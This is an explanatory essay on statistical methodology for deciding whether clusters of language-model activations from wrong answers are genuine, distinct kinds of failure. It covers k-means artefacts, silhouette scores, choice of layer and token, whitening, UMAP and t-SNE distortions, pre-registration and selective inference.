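# Validating categories of model failure discovered by clustering internal states

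## What it means to say that clusters of activations are kinds of failure

People who want to repair large language models usually start by sorting the models' errors. They can sort them by what the model wrote or by what it computed along the way. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a clustering algorithm can group errors whose activations lie close to each other. Clustering alone cannot establish that these groups are separate kinds of failure with separate causes, though they often look that way.

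Suppose an investigator collects 1,000 wrong answers that a model gave to school maths and chemistry questions, and records the model's activations for each answer as a vector (a list of numbers). An algorithm divides the vectors into groups of 620 and 380, and the investigator reads a few dozen answers from each. In the larger group, the model seems to lose track of a quantity halfway through. In the smaller group, it seems to lack the relevant fact. The investigator could easily conclude that these are two kinds of failure.

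The two clusters may be two kinds of failure, in which different internal computations go wrong and each leaves its own trace. But perhaps the larger cluster is mostly arithmetic questions and the smaller mostly chemistry questions, and the model's activations differ between the two subjects even when it answers correctly. Or perhaps the vectors form one continuous cloud, which the algorithm split in two because the investigator asked for two clusters.

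Reading examples does little to show which explanation is right. Arithmetic questions offer more chances to lose track of a quantity, so a split by topic would also look like a split by mechanism. So would a cut through a continuous cloud, because answers from its two ends differ. Yet the explanations call for different repairs. A fix for one of two separate mechanisms should leave the other untouched, whereas the number of clusters cut from a single cloud is arbitrary, since the investigator could have asked for seven instead of two.

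### Activations and the tools for grouping them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token. Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied errors on medical questions in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A 200-token answer from that model produces 6,400 vectors, and Liu kept only the 32 at the last token. Representing each wrong answer by a single vector therefore requires choosing a layer and a token position.

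The individual numbers in a vector are hard to interpret because a network can use the same dimension for several features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses an SAE trained on data from 500 robot runs. It has a dictionary of 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 most active for each vector. An investigator can cluster these short feature lists instead of the raw vectors, or look for single features that accompany failure.

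A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To train one, someone must first label which category each answer belongs to. A clustering algorithm is given no labels and produces its own by assigning every item to a group. This assignment is called a partition. Three families of clustering algorithm are relevant here.

- K-means takes the number of groups, k, from the investigator. It places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes.
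- Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every vector on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups until one remains. The investigator then picks the level at which to cut the resulting tree.
- Density-based clustering looks for crowded regions with sparse regions between them. It can leave stragglers out as noise.

### The silhouette

The most common score for a partition is the silhouette, which compares how close an item is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. In the form that *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives for a model's hidden vectors, a is the item's average distance to the other members of its own group. For every other group there is likewise an average distance from the item to its members, and b is the smallest of these. Then

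s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which always lies between −1 and 1. An item alone in its group gets 0 by convention, and the score of the partition is the average over all items.

Three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 5, with the first two grouped together. The point at 0 is 1 unit from its partner (a) and 5 units from the other group (b), so its silhouette is s = (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. For the point at 1, a is 1 and b is 4, so s = 0.75. The point at 5 is alone and scores 0, which makes the average about 0.52. If 1 is grouped with 5 instead, the point at 1 is 4 units from its partner and 1 unit from the other group, so it scores (1 − 4)/4 = −0.75. The point at 5 scores 0.2, the point at 0 is now alone and scores 0, and the average drops to about −0.18. The average silhouette is therefore higher for the partition that most people would draw by eye.

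That makes it useful for comparing partitions of the same data, but much less useful for deciding whether the data have groups at all.

### Why k-means returns groups whether or not any exist

K-means is designed to group items so as to minimise the sum of squared distances from items to their groups' centres. This criterion doesn't require a gap between groups. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), by the statistician Christian Hennig, points out that k-means penalises large distances within a group and gives little weight to empty space between groups.

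A clustering can score well even when no gap separates the groups. If k-means divides 1,000 equally spaced points on a line into two groups, it cuts the line in the middle. The sum of squared distances falls by three quarters, and the average silhouette score is about 0.63. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.5 is "reasonable". Silhouette scores tend to be lower for vectors with many dimensions, so 0.63 is not a suitable threshold for real activations.

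Something like this happened in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026), a small study of real activations. The researchers ran k-means on vectors from answers with and without hallucinations (fluent but false statements). They chose the number of clusters so that the hallucination rate inside each would be as near to 0% or 100% as possible, but they saw no obvious pattern in the clusters, apart from two with a slightly higher rate. The vectors lay along one horn-like shape whether or not the answer was false, and the shape followed the model's layers, so k-means had only divided a single shape into pieces.

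Choosing k by the silhouette does not remove the problem, because the search covers only the values the investigator allows. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) clustered internal records of maths solutions from eight models and let k range from 5 to 12, so the search could not return fewer than five clusters. On the competition problems of the MATH dataset, it returned that minimum for all eight models. The average silhouette across all models and problem sets was 0.204. Judging whether that is high requires a null model, which shows how data without groups would score under the same procedure.

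Hierarchical clustering has the same weakness, since it builds a tree from any data. A density-based method can in principle find a single dense region, so it is better suited to testing whether groups exist, though the result depends on how much density the investigator requires.

### Discovered categories, imposed categories and catalogues of text

Much of the research that seems to bear on the opening case started from imposed categories rather than clusters. People drew the boundaries first and then looked for them in the activations. Liu, for example, used behaviour to define a category called overthinking, in which the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but gets some of its long answers wrong. A second language model sorted most of the remaining errors into missing knowledge and broken reasoning. Liu then trained probes to tell the three categories apart,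 and they were right 51.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

*Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) also starts with predefined categories, this time from a theory. The theory has three types of hallucination: the model drifts towards the middle of its vector space when the context is weak, it commits to a coherent but wrong region of meaning, or the question needs a combination of ideas that the model lacks. In an earlier paper in the series, Korun induced all three in GPT-2-small, an old and small model. The missing-combination type differed from the others in the length of its vectors, but the other two did not separate when Korun used all the dimensions. The activations therefore only partly matched the taxonomy. This partial failure is informative in a way that a successful probe often is not, because a probe can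 succeed with any label that correlates with something in the vectors, including topic.

Other work discovers its categories by clustering. *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) took a model's errors on a training set, recorded the final-layer vector at the last token of each question and wrong answer, and ran k-means on those vectors. This is nearly the same as the opening case. Goudarzi and colleagues also discovered their clusters, but they clustered right and wrong solutions together, so their groups are at most ways of solving a problem. Mao and colleagues likewise mixed good and bad answers.

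Imposed categories and discovered clusters need different evidence. An imposed category already has a meaning, but it may not match the structure of the model's internal states. The activations in a discovered cluster are known to be close together, but everything else about the cluster is open, including its name, which somebody usually adds after reading a handful of examples.

Discovery also does not have to involve activations. In *FailureScope* (2026), the clusters are based mainly on which models pass and fail which tasks. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), a language model writes a description of each error, and a density-based algorithm groups the errors using both the descriptions and the questions. The method includes the descriptions because clusters based on the questions alone tended to follow topic and lump different errors together.

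The largest catalogue of this sort is ErrorAtlas, which Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues built from a sample of about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, roughly a tenth of the failures available (*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, 2026). For each failure, an analyst model received the question, the wrong answer and, where available, a reference answer and other models' correct answers. It identified what a correct solution required, found the first major error and gave that error a short free-form label. A language model then grouped the labels into categories in batches, revising the categories as it went, and assigned every failure to one of them. ErrorAtlas has 17 top-level categories, including computation errors, unit conversion errors, unjustified refusals and omissions of something the question asked for. Omissions are one of the most common categories, and the researchers consider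 them badly under-studied.

ErrorAtlas groups failures by what is visible in the model's answers. Two computation errors can have different internal causes, and a single internal fault could produce a computation error in one answer and a missing element in another. A match between clusters of activations and ErrorAtlas categories would be informative, but it would not show that either grouping follows the mechanisms behind the failures, nor would a mismatch refute the clusters.

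### What "real" can mean

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that no method can find the true clusters, because the data do not determine what should count as one. He distinguishes a constructive aim, where the researcher wants a convenient division whether or not it reflects an existing structure, from a realist aim, where the groups should match such a structure. These aims call for clusters with different properties. Someone who will show users one picture per group needs every item to be close to its group's centre, while someone delimiting biological species may need widely spread groups, which k-means would split.

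In FLEx, Avsian and colleagues used clusters to choose a few errors for people to explain, one from each cluster, and put a summary of the explanations in front of every new question. On a test of counterfactual reasoning, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.66 percentage points across their models, compared with 3.46 when they picked the errors at random. On grade-school maths, accuracy rose by 1.55 points with clustering and fell by 5.65 with random selection. The method would have worked just as well if the clusters were arbitrary slices of a continuous cloud, because slices also spread out the chosen examples. Avsian and colleagues call the clusters distinct failure patterns, but they did not test this, and their result does not depend on it.

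Hennig writes that "most clustering methods implicitly define their own truth". His best illustration is an artificial distribution built from five bell-shaped components. Two of the components share a centre and differ only in shape, so the distribution has four peaks. Two of those peaks have no deep valley between them, so at a suitable density threshold there are three dense regions. The correct number of clusters is therefore five, four or three, depending on whether a cluster is defined as a component, a peak or a dense region. K-means with k set to 5 produces a partition that matches none of these.

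If the points in Hennig's example were failures and each component were a mechanism, a search for peaks would miss one of the five mechanisms, because two of them would have produced points around the same spot. Hennig also warns that a real category need not form a cluster. Men and women, for example, may give much the same answers in an attitude survey. Similarly, two distinct mechanisms may produce activations with no gap between them at the layer the investigator happened to examine, so failing to find clusters is weak evidence against distinct kinds of failure.

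Researchers still have to justify their choice. Hennig asks them to say in advance what sort of cluster they want and why, and then to check the clusters they find against what he calls "reality outside our control". If they change their minds after seeing the data, which is common and often sensible, they normally need to confirm the result on new data.

Saying that clusters of activations are kinds of failure is a realist claim, so it needs an account of the structure that the clusters are supposed to match. Philosophers study this question under the name of natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists several proposed criteria. The one that matters most here is that a kind should support inductive inference, so that we can learn about the rest of its members from some of them. Jade fails this test because the name covers two minerals, though people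 took it for one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* gives "round and green things" as an example of a class that tells us only about the property used to pick out its members. A cluster of activations may have the same problem, since its members may have nothing in common except that their activations are close.

The philosopher Richard Boyd offered an explanation of why some categories are more useful than others. In his account, a kind is a family of properties that regularly occur together because some mechanism causes them to. Diseases are an example. According to *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026), the underlying disease process explains why certain symptoms, responses to treatment and prognoses tend to occur together. Members of a failure category of this sort would share an internal fault, which would also make them similar in other ways,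 such as which prompts trigger them and which repairs work.

On Boyd's view, kinds can have vague edges, so a few answers that fall between the two groups in the opening case would not refute the claim that the groups are kinds of failure. Other philosophers are stricter and allow no smooth transition from one kind to another, as there is none between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. Boyd's view also makes the claim depend on what counts as the same mechanism. Carl Craver objects that this is partly a matter of convention, since people decide when two mechanisms are of one type and where one ends and the next begins. The objection is a serious one for neural networks. If two wrong answers go through the same faulty step in different layers, an investigator can defensibly count one mechanism or two, and should say which level of detail the count assumes.

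Matthew Slater proposes dropping Boyd's requirement of a common cause and asking only that the properties occur together reliably enough to support inference. This disagreement affects how much evidence a failure category needs. Under Slater's standard, but not Boyd's, a cluster that reliably predicts something new about its members could qualify even if its cause is unknown. Slater's standard seems enough for choosing which errors to send to which human reviewer, but anyone who wants to repair the model by acting on the cause needs Boyd's.

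### Six claims that need separate evidence

"These clusters are kinds of failure" packs together at least six claims.

1. Separation: the vectors form distinct groups, with fewer items in between than one continuous cloud would have.
2. Independence from surface properties: the grouping survives among failures that match in topic, length and wording.
3. Stability: the same grouping comes back with fresh failures from the same model, reworded prompts or another random start. (Researchers often measure the agreement between two partitions with the adjusted Rand index.)
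4. Recurrence in other models: corresponding groups appear in models that other people trained, or that the same people trained again.
5. Causal distinctness: one intervention changes the first category and spares the second, and another does the reverse.
6. Predictive value: knowing an answer's category tells the investigator something that did not go into forming it, such as which repair will help.

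Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. Suppose the 1,000 vectors fall into two groups with a wide gap between them. A difference in topic, such as arithmetic versus chemistry, could produce the same gap, so the separation does not rule out topic as the explanation.

A grouping that is unrelated to topic, length or wording may still be arbitrary, since a random partition is unrelated to them too. If the cloud of activations is round, k-means can cut it equally well in any direction, so the cut depends on the starting centres and on chance variation in the sample. The resulting clusters may well be unrelated to topic, but they may also be unrelated to the clusters that the next run returns.

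A stable grouping can be specific to one model. Training may leave a model with a quirk that shows up in every new batch of its errors but in no other model. Liu's measurements suggest how much models can differ. For each error category, Liu computed the direction in activation space from the category's average vector to the average vector of correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for different categories were close, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean identical directions). In Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, the average was 0.34, although the categories were defined the same way. A quirk of one model can still be a genuine kind of failure in that model, and it matters to whoever has to repair it, but it does not support a claim about language models in general.

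Liu's study also shows that a signal can recur across models without evidence that it causes the failures. Probes could tell the three categories apart better than chance in both models. But adding directions associated with the failures to the activations (steering) did not reliably improve accuracy in either model, across 29 settings on Llama and nine on Qwen. This does not prove that overthinking lacks a mechanism of its own, since other interventions might affect it.

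Identifying the cause of an error also doesn't guarantee better predictions. Two faults might sit in different parts of the network, so that an investigator can switch off either one alone, yet produce errors that look the same, arise on the same questions and respond to the same retraining. Knowing which fault caused a given answer would then not help predict anything else that anyone wanted to know. In medicine, two different infections can likewise call for the same drug and run the same course.

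The later of the six claims don't guarantee the earlier ones either. For example, k-means may split a long, gapless cloud of activations across the middle every time, so the clusters are stable. The half in which an answer falls may even predict how well a repair will work, because position along the cloud predicts it. In that case the investigator has mistaken a useful scale for two kinds of failure.

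## Choices in collecting and clustering the activations that shape the result

Before clustering, an investigator who starts with 1,000 wrong answers must choose which answers to use, where in the model to read the activations, how to scale them, and how many groups to ask for. Each choice can create or hide groups, or change their boundaries.

### Which answers to include

Someone has to decide which answers count as failures, and the grading may be unreliable. Mao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label hallucinations in other models' answers, and it was right 75.2% of the time on a benchmark with known labels. At that accuracy, a tight cluster of "failures" could consist of mislabelled correct answers. Checking the members nearest each cluster's centre against reference answers should expose this.

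Filters can do more damage, because they may remove most of the failures. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why small Qwen3 models preferred a wrong token to a better one. They kept a failure only if they could find the first wrong token and a replacement that put the answer back on a correct path. This kept between 17% and 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. On a test of instruction-following, 67% were excluded because no replacement token corrected the answer. The filter suits their purpose, but it favours errors that depend on one token over errors that build up across several steps. Any clusters found after filtering describe a minority of failures, and readers can tell how small that minority is only if researchers report the number excluded at each stage, as Tan and colleagues do.

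Investigators must also choose whether to cluster correct answers along with the failures. Clustering failures alone makes differences among them easiest to detect, but correct answers might split the same way. Clustering both together may sort answers by subject, because differences between subjects are often larger than differences between right and wrong answers. A reasonable compromise is to pair each failure with a correct answer that the model gave to the same question on another attempt, cluster only the failures, and then assign each correct answer to the nearest cluster centre. If both members of a pair nearly always fall in the same cluster, the clusters probably reflect types of question rather than types of failure.

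Questions that the tested model got right also help with naming clusters. *ProbeLLM* takes failures from the edge of a cluster, pairs each with the nearest question that the tested model got right, and shows both to the language model that describes the cluster. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compared a prompt that contained only questions the tested model got wrong with one that contrasted them with questions it got right. Without that contrast, "involves fractions" can look like a failure pattern even if the model gets most fraction questions right.

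### Token position and layer

Reading activations at the last token of the question is convenient because the model has not yet written anything, so answer length cannot affect them. These activations carry some information about failure. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a probe that used them to predict which competition problems a reasoning model would fail. But the model has not yet made its mistake, so clustering these activations is likely to group questions by subject and difficulty.

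Activations collected at the last token of an answer come after the mistake, but also after everything else in the answer, and that token may be a full stop in one answer and a digit in another. The first wrong token is closer to the mistake but harder to locate. Tan and colleagues asked four language models to find it. On three benchmarks, at least two of the four chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and came within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89%.

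Averaging over all the tokens avoids having to choose among them, but it dilutes a fault that lasts only a few tokens. It can also greatly change how similar the representations of different texts are. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, a type of language model that keeps a running summary of the text. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, the final summaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. When the researchers averaged the same model's token outputs instead, the similarity was 0.453.

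When activations are collected at a bad token position, the clusters often follow individual words. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, clustered the activations of GPT-OSS-20B at every token while it solved maths problems. The raw vectors mostly grouped by token, and in one solution the cluster changed every two or three tokens. An investigator with one vector per answer can check for this more quickly by listing the tokens at the chosen position in each cluster.

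Early layers usually stay close to the wording of the text and the last layers close to the next token, so middle layers are a common starting point. The choice of layer has to be the same for every answer, but Mao and colleagues broke this rule. For each hallucinated answer, they ranked the layers by how closely the model's attention followed the hallucination labels and kept the vectors from the top five. For answers without hallucinations, they kept the vectors from all 32 layers. If the two kinds of answer were equally common, half the vectors from a layer that always made the top five would come from hallucinated answers, compared with none from a layer that never did, even if the activations held no trace of hallucination. The vectors also differed visibly by layer, so the clusters could have picked up this imbalance, which may explain why two of them had slightly higher hallucination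 rates.

### Activations, features or attributions

The information in a vector affects the clusters at least as much as where the vector comes from. ProbeLLM added error descriptions to the questions to keep the clusters from simply following topic. *FailureScope*, which gives test results most of the weight, grouped general-knowledge questions with programming tasks. Neither study clustered activations, but an investigator who does so to find kinds of failure also needs vectors that reflect the failure.

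Raw activations leave nothing out, so topic, language and formatting can shape the clusters as well as the error. SAE features are easier to interpret, but they skew the clusters towards whatever the dictionary happens to contain. The evidence that they help is mixed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* trained a classifier to recognise predefined types of failure. The classifier worked better on features from transcoders (relatives of SAEs that imitate one component of a layer) than on the model's own vectors, in both a 4-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model. Earlier work had found no average advantage for SAE features across 113 classification tasks. The new result may also be partly due to size, since the feature vectors had 983,040 entries, 40 to 64 times as many as the raw ones, and the researchers did not test a random encoding of the same width.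 The transcoders reproduced only 34% to 56% of the variance in the component's output, so clustering their features would miss any failure whose trace lies in the rest.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method, Representational Effective Theory, trains a small network to compress all the activations up to a given token into a 128-number summary that predicts the next token's summary. Clusters of these summaries changed less often, about every seven tokens in the same solution, and matched phases of work such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking. The model passes through these phases whether or not it gets the answer right, so the clusters are not categories of failure. They could still help to locate failures, for instance by showing which phase the model was in at its first wrong token. I would not expect them to reveal a one-token slip, though, because the method favours information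 that persists.

Attribution comes closest to the mechanism because it traces how much each token and layer contributed to the wrong choice. Tan and colleagues attributed the gap between the model's scores for the wrong token and for its replacement. For 23 failures that the input tokens alone could not explain, they recorded how the preference for the wrong token built up layer by layer. K-means with k = 3 gave groups of 13, 3 and 7, in which the preference appeared to grow steadily, surge late and rise early, respectively. They then clustered the same failures by where the preference came from: the token's own position, the marker that opens the text, or other tokens. The adjusted Rand index between the two partitions was −0.004, no better than chance. Tan and colleagues concluded that no single clustering captures the variety of these failures, and they call their three groups descriptive.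 The comparison is rough with only 23 failures, but it shows that two sensible descriptions of the same errors can produce unrelated groups.

### Scaling, and why raw vectors look alike

Two activation vectors from unrelated texts can have a cosine similarity of 0.99. This happens because activations share a large common part. Each vector is the overall mean, μ, plus a deviation of its own. If the deviations are r times as long as the mean and point in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity between two vectors is about

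1 / (1 + r²)

With r = 0.1, the similarity is 0.99, whatever the texts are about. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged GPT-2's vectors for each type of token and found that the length of the overall mean grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. At the last layer, the typical deviation was only 0.3 times as long as the mean, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.92. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, instead sampled vectors from running text and measured an average similarity of 0.997 in GPT-2's final layer.

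Subtracting the mean removes the part that all the vectors share. This doesn't affect k-means with Euclidean distance, because shifting every vector by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. It matters a great deal for cosine similarity and for any method that first scales vectors to length 1. Scaling to length 1 would also erase the difference in length that set apart one of Korun's hallucination types.

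Even after centring, the vectors may vary far more in some directions than in others, so that a few directions decide which vectors count as close. Whitening equalises the variance. In the version that Ono and colleagues use, each vector x becomes

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ), with Σ^(−1/2) = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, the columns of U are its eigenvectors (uncorrelated directions in the data), and Λ holds the variance along each of them. The formula divides the values along each direction by their standard deviation. Values along a direction with variance 100 shrink tenfold, those along a direction with variance 0.25 double, and both sets end up with variance 1. After whitening, the average similarity between GPT-2's vectors fell to nearly zero.

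Whitening can also hide real clusters. Suppose two equally large clusters have centres 10 units apart in one direction, and each has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The gap raises the overall variance in that direction to 1 + 5² = 26, so whitening shrinks the distance between the centres to 10/√26, or about 2, while the spread in thousands of other directions stays at 1. Estimating μ and Σ from separate reference text, as Ono and colleagues did for their word-bias tests, largely avoids this if the reference text does not contain the same two groups.

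Dividing by the variance in each direction also takes a lot of data. The deviations of 1,000 vectors from their mean span at most 999 directions, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions the variance in the remaining directions is zero, and the formula can't divide by it. Ono and colleagues used 100,000 reference vectors. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used 600 per layer and added 0.001 to the variance in every direction. That makes the calculation possible, but any direction in which the 600 vectors did not vary gets a weight of 1,000 in the similarity score.

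Whitening equalises variance across directions, which does not necessarily make distances more meaningful. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), whitening reduced the agreement between word positions and people's ratings of the words on 28 scales. It makes sense to try both whitening and plain centring, because a partition that appears only after whitening may consist of amplified noise. If whitening makes a partition disappear, that partition may have depended on a single dominant direction, such as answer length.

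### Dimension reduction and the gaps in UMAP plots

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance and drops the others. Mao and colleagues used it to reduce 4,544 dimensions to 100. PCA can discard a low-variance direction in which two kinds of failure differ, but it cannot split a continuous cloud of points into separate groups.

Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, produce the plots of coloured islands that often accompany claims about clusters. Both find each vector's nearest neighbours, then arrange the points on a page by pulling neighbours together and pushing all points apart. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review, explains that UMAP pulls harder than t-SNE, which makes its clusters more compact and pronounced. If a long cloud of activations is slightly thinner in the middle, few neighbour links cross the thin stretch,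 so little holds the two halves together and the plot may show them as separate islands. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) traces such false clusters to discontinuities, where the map from the original space to the page jumps.

A t-SNE plot does not reveal how separate the clusters in the data are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a perfectly clustered plot, with a silhouette of 1, can come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to 0. t-SNE turns the distance d between items i and j into a neighbour probability proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the size of item i's neighbourhood. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies all of item i's terms by the same factor, which cancels when the terms are scaled to sum to 1, so the probabilities stay the same.

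For example, let items be 1 unit apart within a cluster and 3 units apart across clusters, which gives a silhouette of 0.67. Adding 991 to every squared distance raises the distances to about 31.50 and 31.62. The silhouette falls to 0.004, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. Noise spread over thousands of dimensions has roughly this effect, because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance. The islands in the plot may therefore reflect a real but tiny difference, and the white space between them doesn't show its size.

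UMAP's distortions can affect the clustering. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) clustered the activations of a neural network that decodes radio signals. After UMAP, the clustering algorithm returned 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, it returned 139 clusters that were easier to interpret, but left more of the data unclustered. The researchers suspect that UMAP split continuous regions. UMAP's output also depends partly on chance. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two UMAP plots of the same data, made with the same settings, that place the classes differently.

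It is safer to cluster and score the vectors in the original space, or after PCA, and to use UMAP only for illustration. *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (2025) presents a t-SNE plot with separate clusters labelled as API misuse, calculation errors and hallucinations, and reports a silhouette score of 0.42, against 0.11 for an older system. The plot is weak evidence for distinct failure modes, and the silhouette score strengthens it only if it was computed on the original vectors.

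### The algorithm and the number of clusters

K-means assigns every failure to a cluster, including those that resemble no others, whereas a density-based algorithm may leave a large share unassigned. ProbeLLM's density-based algorithm left 32% to 51% of the test cases out of its categories, depending on the model under test.

Density-based algorithms also have settings that influence the number of clusters. ProbeLLM varied two of them over a grid of 25 combinations. For pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination, it measured the fraction of all combinations in which they did so. The average fraction ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across four models. ProbeLLM describes this as high, but at the lower end, such pairs stayed together in little more than half the combinations on average.

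They also found that models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.864), which they interpreted as a sign of more diverse weaknesses. But every model was tested on the same number of questions, so the weaker models had more failures to cluster, and that alone could raise the number of clusters.

With k-means, the investigator has to choose the number of clusters, k. One common method plots the total squared distance to the cluster centres against k and looks for an "elbow", the point after which adding clusters reduces the distance only slightly. Another picks the k with the highest silhouette score. Neither method can show that there is only one group, because the curve can't bend at its first point, k = 1, and the silhouette is defined only for two or more clusters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose 64 clusters, merged into 12 larger groups, because that gave specific names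 and readable results. This is a sound reason if the aim is a useful summary, but it isn't evidence that the data contain 12 distinct kinds.

Mao and colleagues chose k, the number of clusters, by purity. They scored each cluster by its percentage of hallucinated or non-hallucinated answers, whichever was smaller, and took the k with the lowest average score. A cluster with a 20% hallucination rate scored 20, and one with a 95% rate scored 5. Small clusters score well by chance. If half of all vectors come from hallucinated answers, large random clusters score close to 50, random clusters of four average about 31, and clusters of one score a perfect 0. Because the researchers selected k for purity, they could not cite the purity of the clusters as evidence that hallucinations form distinct groups. They would need to measure purity again on answers they had not used to choose k.

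Before naming a cluster, researchers can use a decoy test to check whether its members share a pattern. One such test used activations from ordinary text in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language-model judge saw 20 snippets from a single cluster and 20 from 20 different clusters, and it identified the real cluster about 97% of the time, even with only 64 clusters. But the snippets were the ones nearest the cluster's centre, which are likely to be the most alike. Passing the test is also evidence only that a cluster is coherent, not that it is separate from the others. Slices of a continuous cloud of activations could pass too, because the members of a slice resemble each other more than a random mixture does.

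### What to fix before looking

Choosing among two token positions, four layers, three kinds of input, three ways of scaling, two algorithms and eleven values of k gives 1,584 possible partitions of the same failures. Some will look convincing by chance, so the investigator should write down a plan before seeing any clusters.

1. **Split the failures by prompt family.** A family contains every rewording of a question, every copy with different numbers, and every answer that the model gave to any of them. Whole families go into either the discovery set or the confirmation set. If the investigator splits by individual answer instead, a cluster that consists of one question template will reappear in the confirmation set simply because the template is there too.
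2. **Fit everything on the discovery set.** This includes the mean, the whitening matrix, the PCA directions, the cluster centres and the names. The investigator then applies them unchanged to the confirmation set. Ustaomeroglu and Qu went a step further and used separate sets of documents to fit their clusters, name them and test them.
3. **List the alternatives.** The plan names one main procedure and a few variations, such as a neighbouring layer or whitening in place of centring, with a reason for each. It also gives the rule for choosing k, which must not rely on any property that will later serve as evidence, and says what result would count as finding no clusters.
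4. **Record every partition examined.** The record includes those abandoned after a glance at a plot, with their settings, clustering seed, cluster sizes and scores, and the reason for dropping them.

Investigators can revise these choices after seeing the discovery set, as long as they record the change. Once results from the confirmation set have influenced a choice, that set becomes part of the discovery set, and the next test needs new prompt families.

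## Testing whether there are separate groups at all

Suppose someone draws 200 numbers from a single normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and splits them at zero. The lower half will have a mean near −0.80 and the upper half a mean near +0.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 within each. An ordinary t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

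t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 19

All the numbers here come from one group, but the split put every low number in one half and every high number in the other, so the halves had to differ. The t of 19 is therefore not evidence of separate groups, though it would be overwhelming evidence of a difference between two groups fixed in advance, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰. More data only makes the result look stronger, and with 2,000 draws t rises to about 59.

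K-means does the same thing in many dimensions, since making groups compact also pushes their centres apart. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, ran simulations in which the clusters they compared had the same true mean. An ordinary test still found a significant difference in 85% to 100% of runs. A significant difference in activations between two clusters of failures is therefore little evidence that they are separate groups.

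The problem also affects single features, which matters when people name a cluster after the SAE features that set it apart. In *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, Chen and Gao (2023) simulated 150 items with ten features, only two of which differed between the true groups. After k-means, a standard test gave far too many small p-values for features that did not differ.

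### Why fresh data may not help

Testing on new data, the usual guard against overfitting, isn't enough here. Suppose the investigator learns the rule "negative or positive" from the first 200 numbers, draws 200 more, labels them with the rule and compares only the new halves. Their means are again near −0.80 and +0.80, and t is again about 19, because the rule splits the new numbers by the same values that the test compares.

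Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated data that had no groups. They clustered one part of the data, used a classifier to assign the rest to the clusters, and tested for differences between clusters using only the rest. Over 2,000 simulated datasets, they still found differences far too often. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, got the same result with k-means.

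An investigator who assigns each failure in a confirmation set to the nearest cluster centre, then shows that the resulting groups have different activations, gains no evidence that the groups are separate. New data do help if the test compares the groups on something the assignment rule did not use, such as whether a repair works, or if the test ignores the group labels altogether.

### Comparing the data with one simulated group

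A better approach is to find out how clustered a single group would look. The investigator chooses a null model with no separate groups, simulates many datasets from it, clusters each one the same way as the real data, and compares the scores. Splitting the 200 numbers in the example gives an average silhouette of about 0.55. Other samples from a single normal distribution score about the same, so 0.55 is not evidence of two groups.

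The gap statistic applies this idea to choosing the number of clusters, k. Let W be the sum of squared distances from items to their cluster centres. Then

Gap(k) = average of log W over the simulated datasets − log W for the real data

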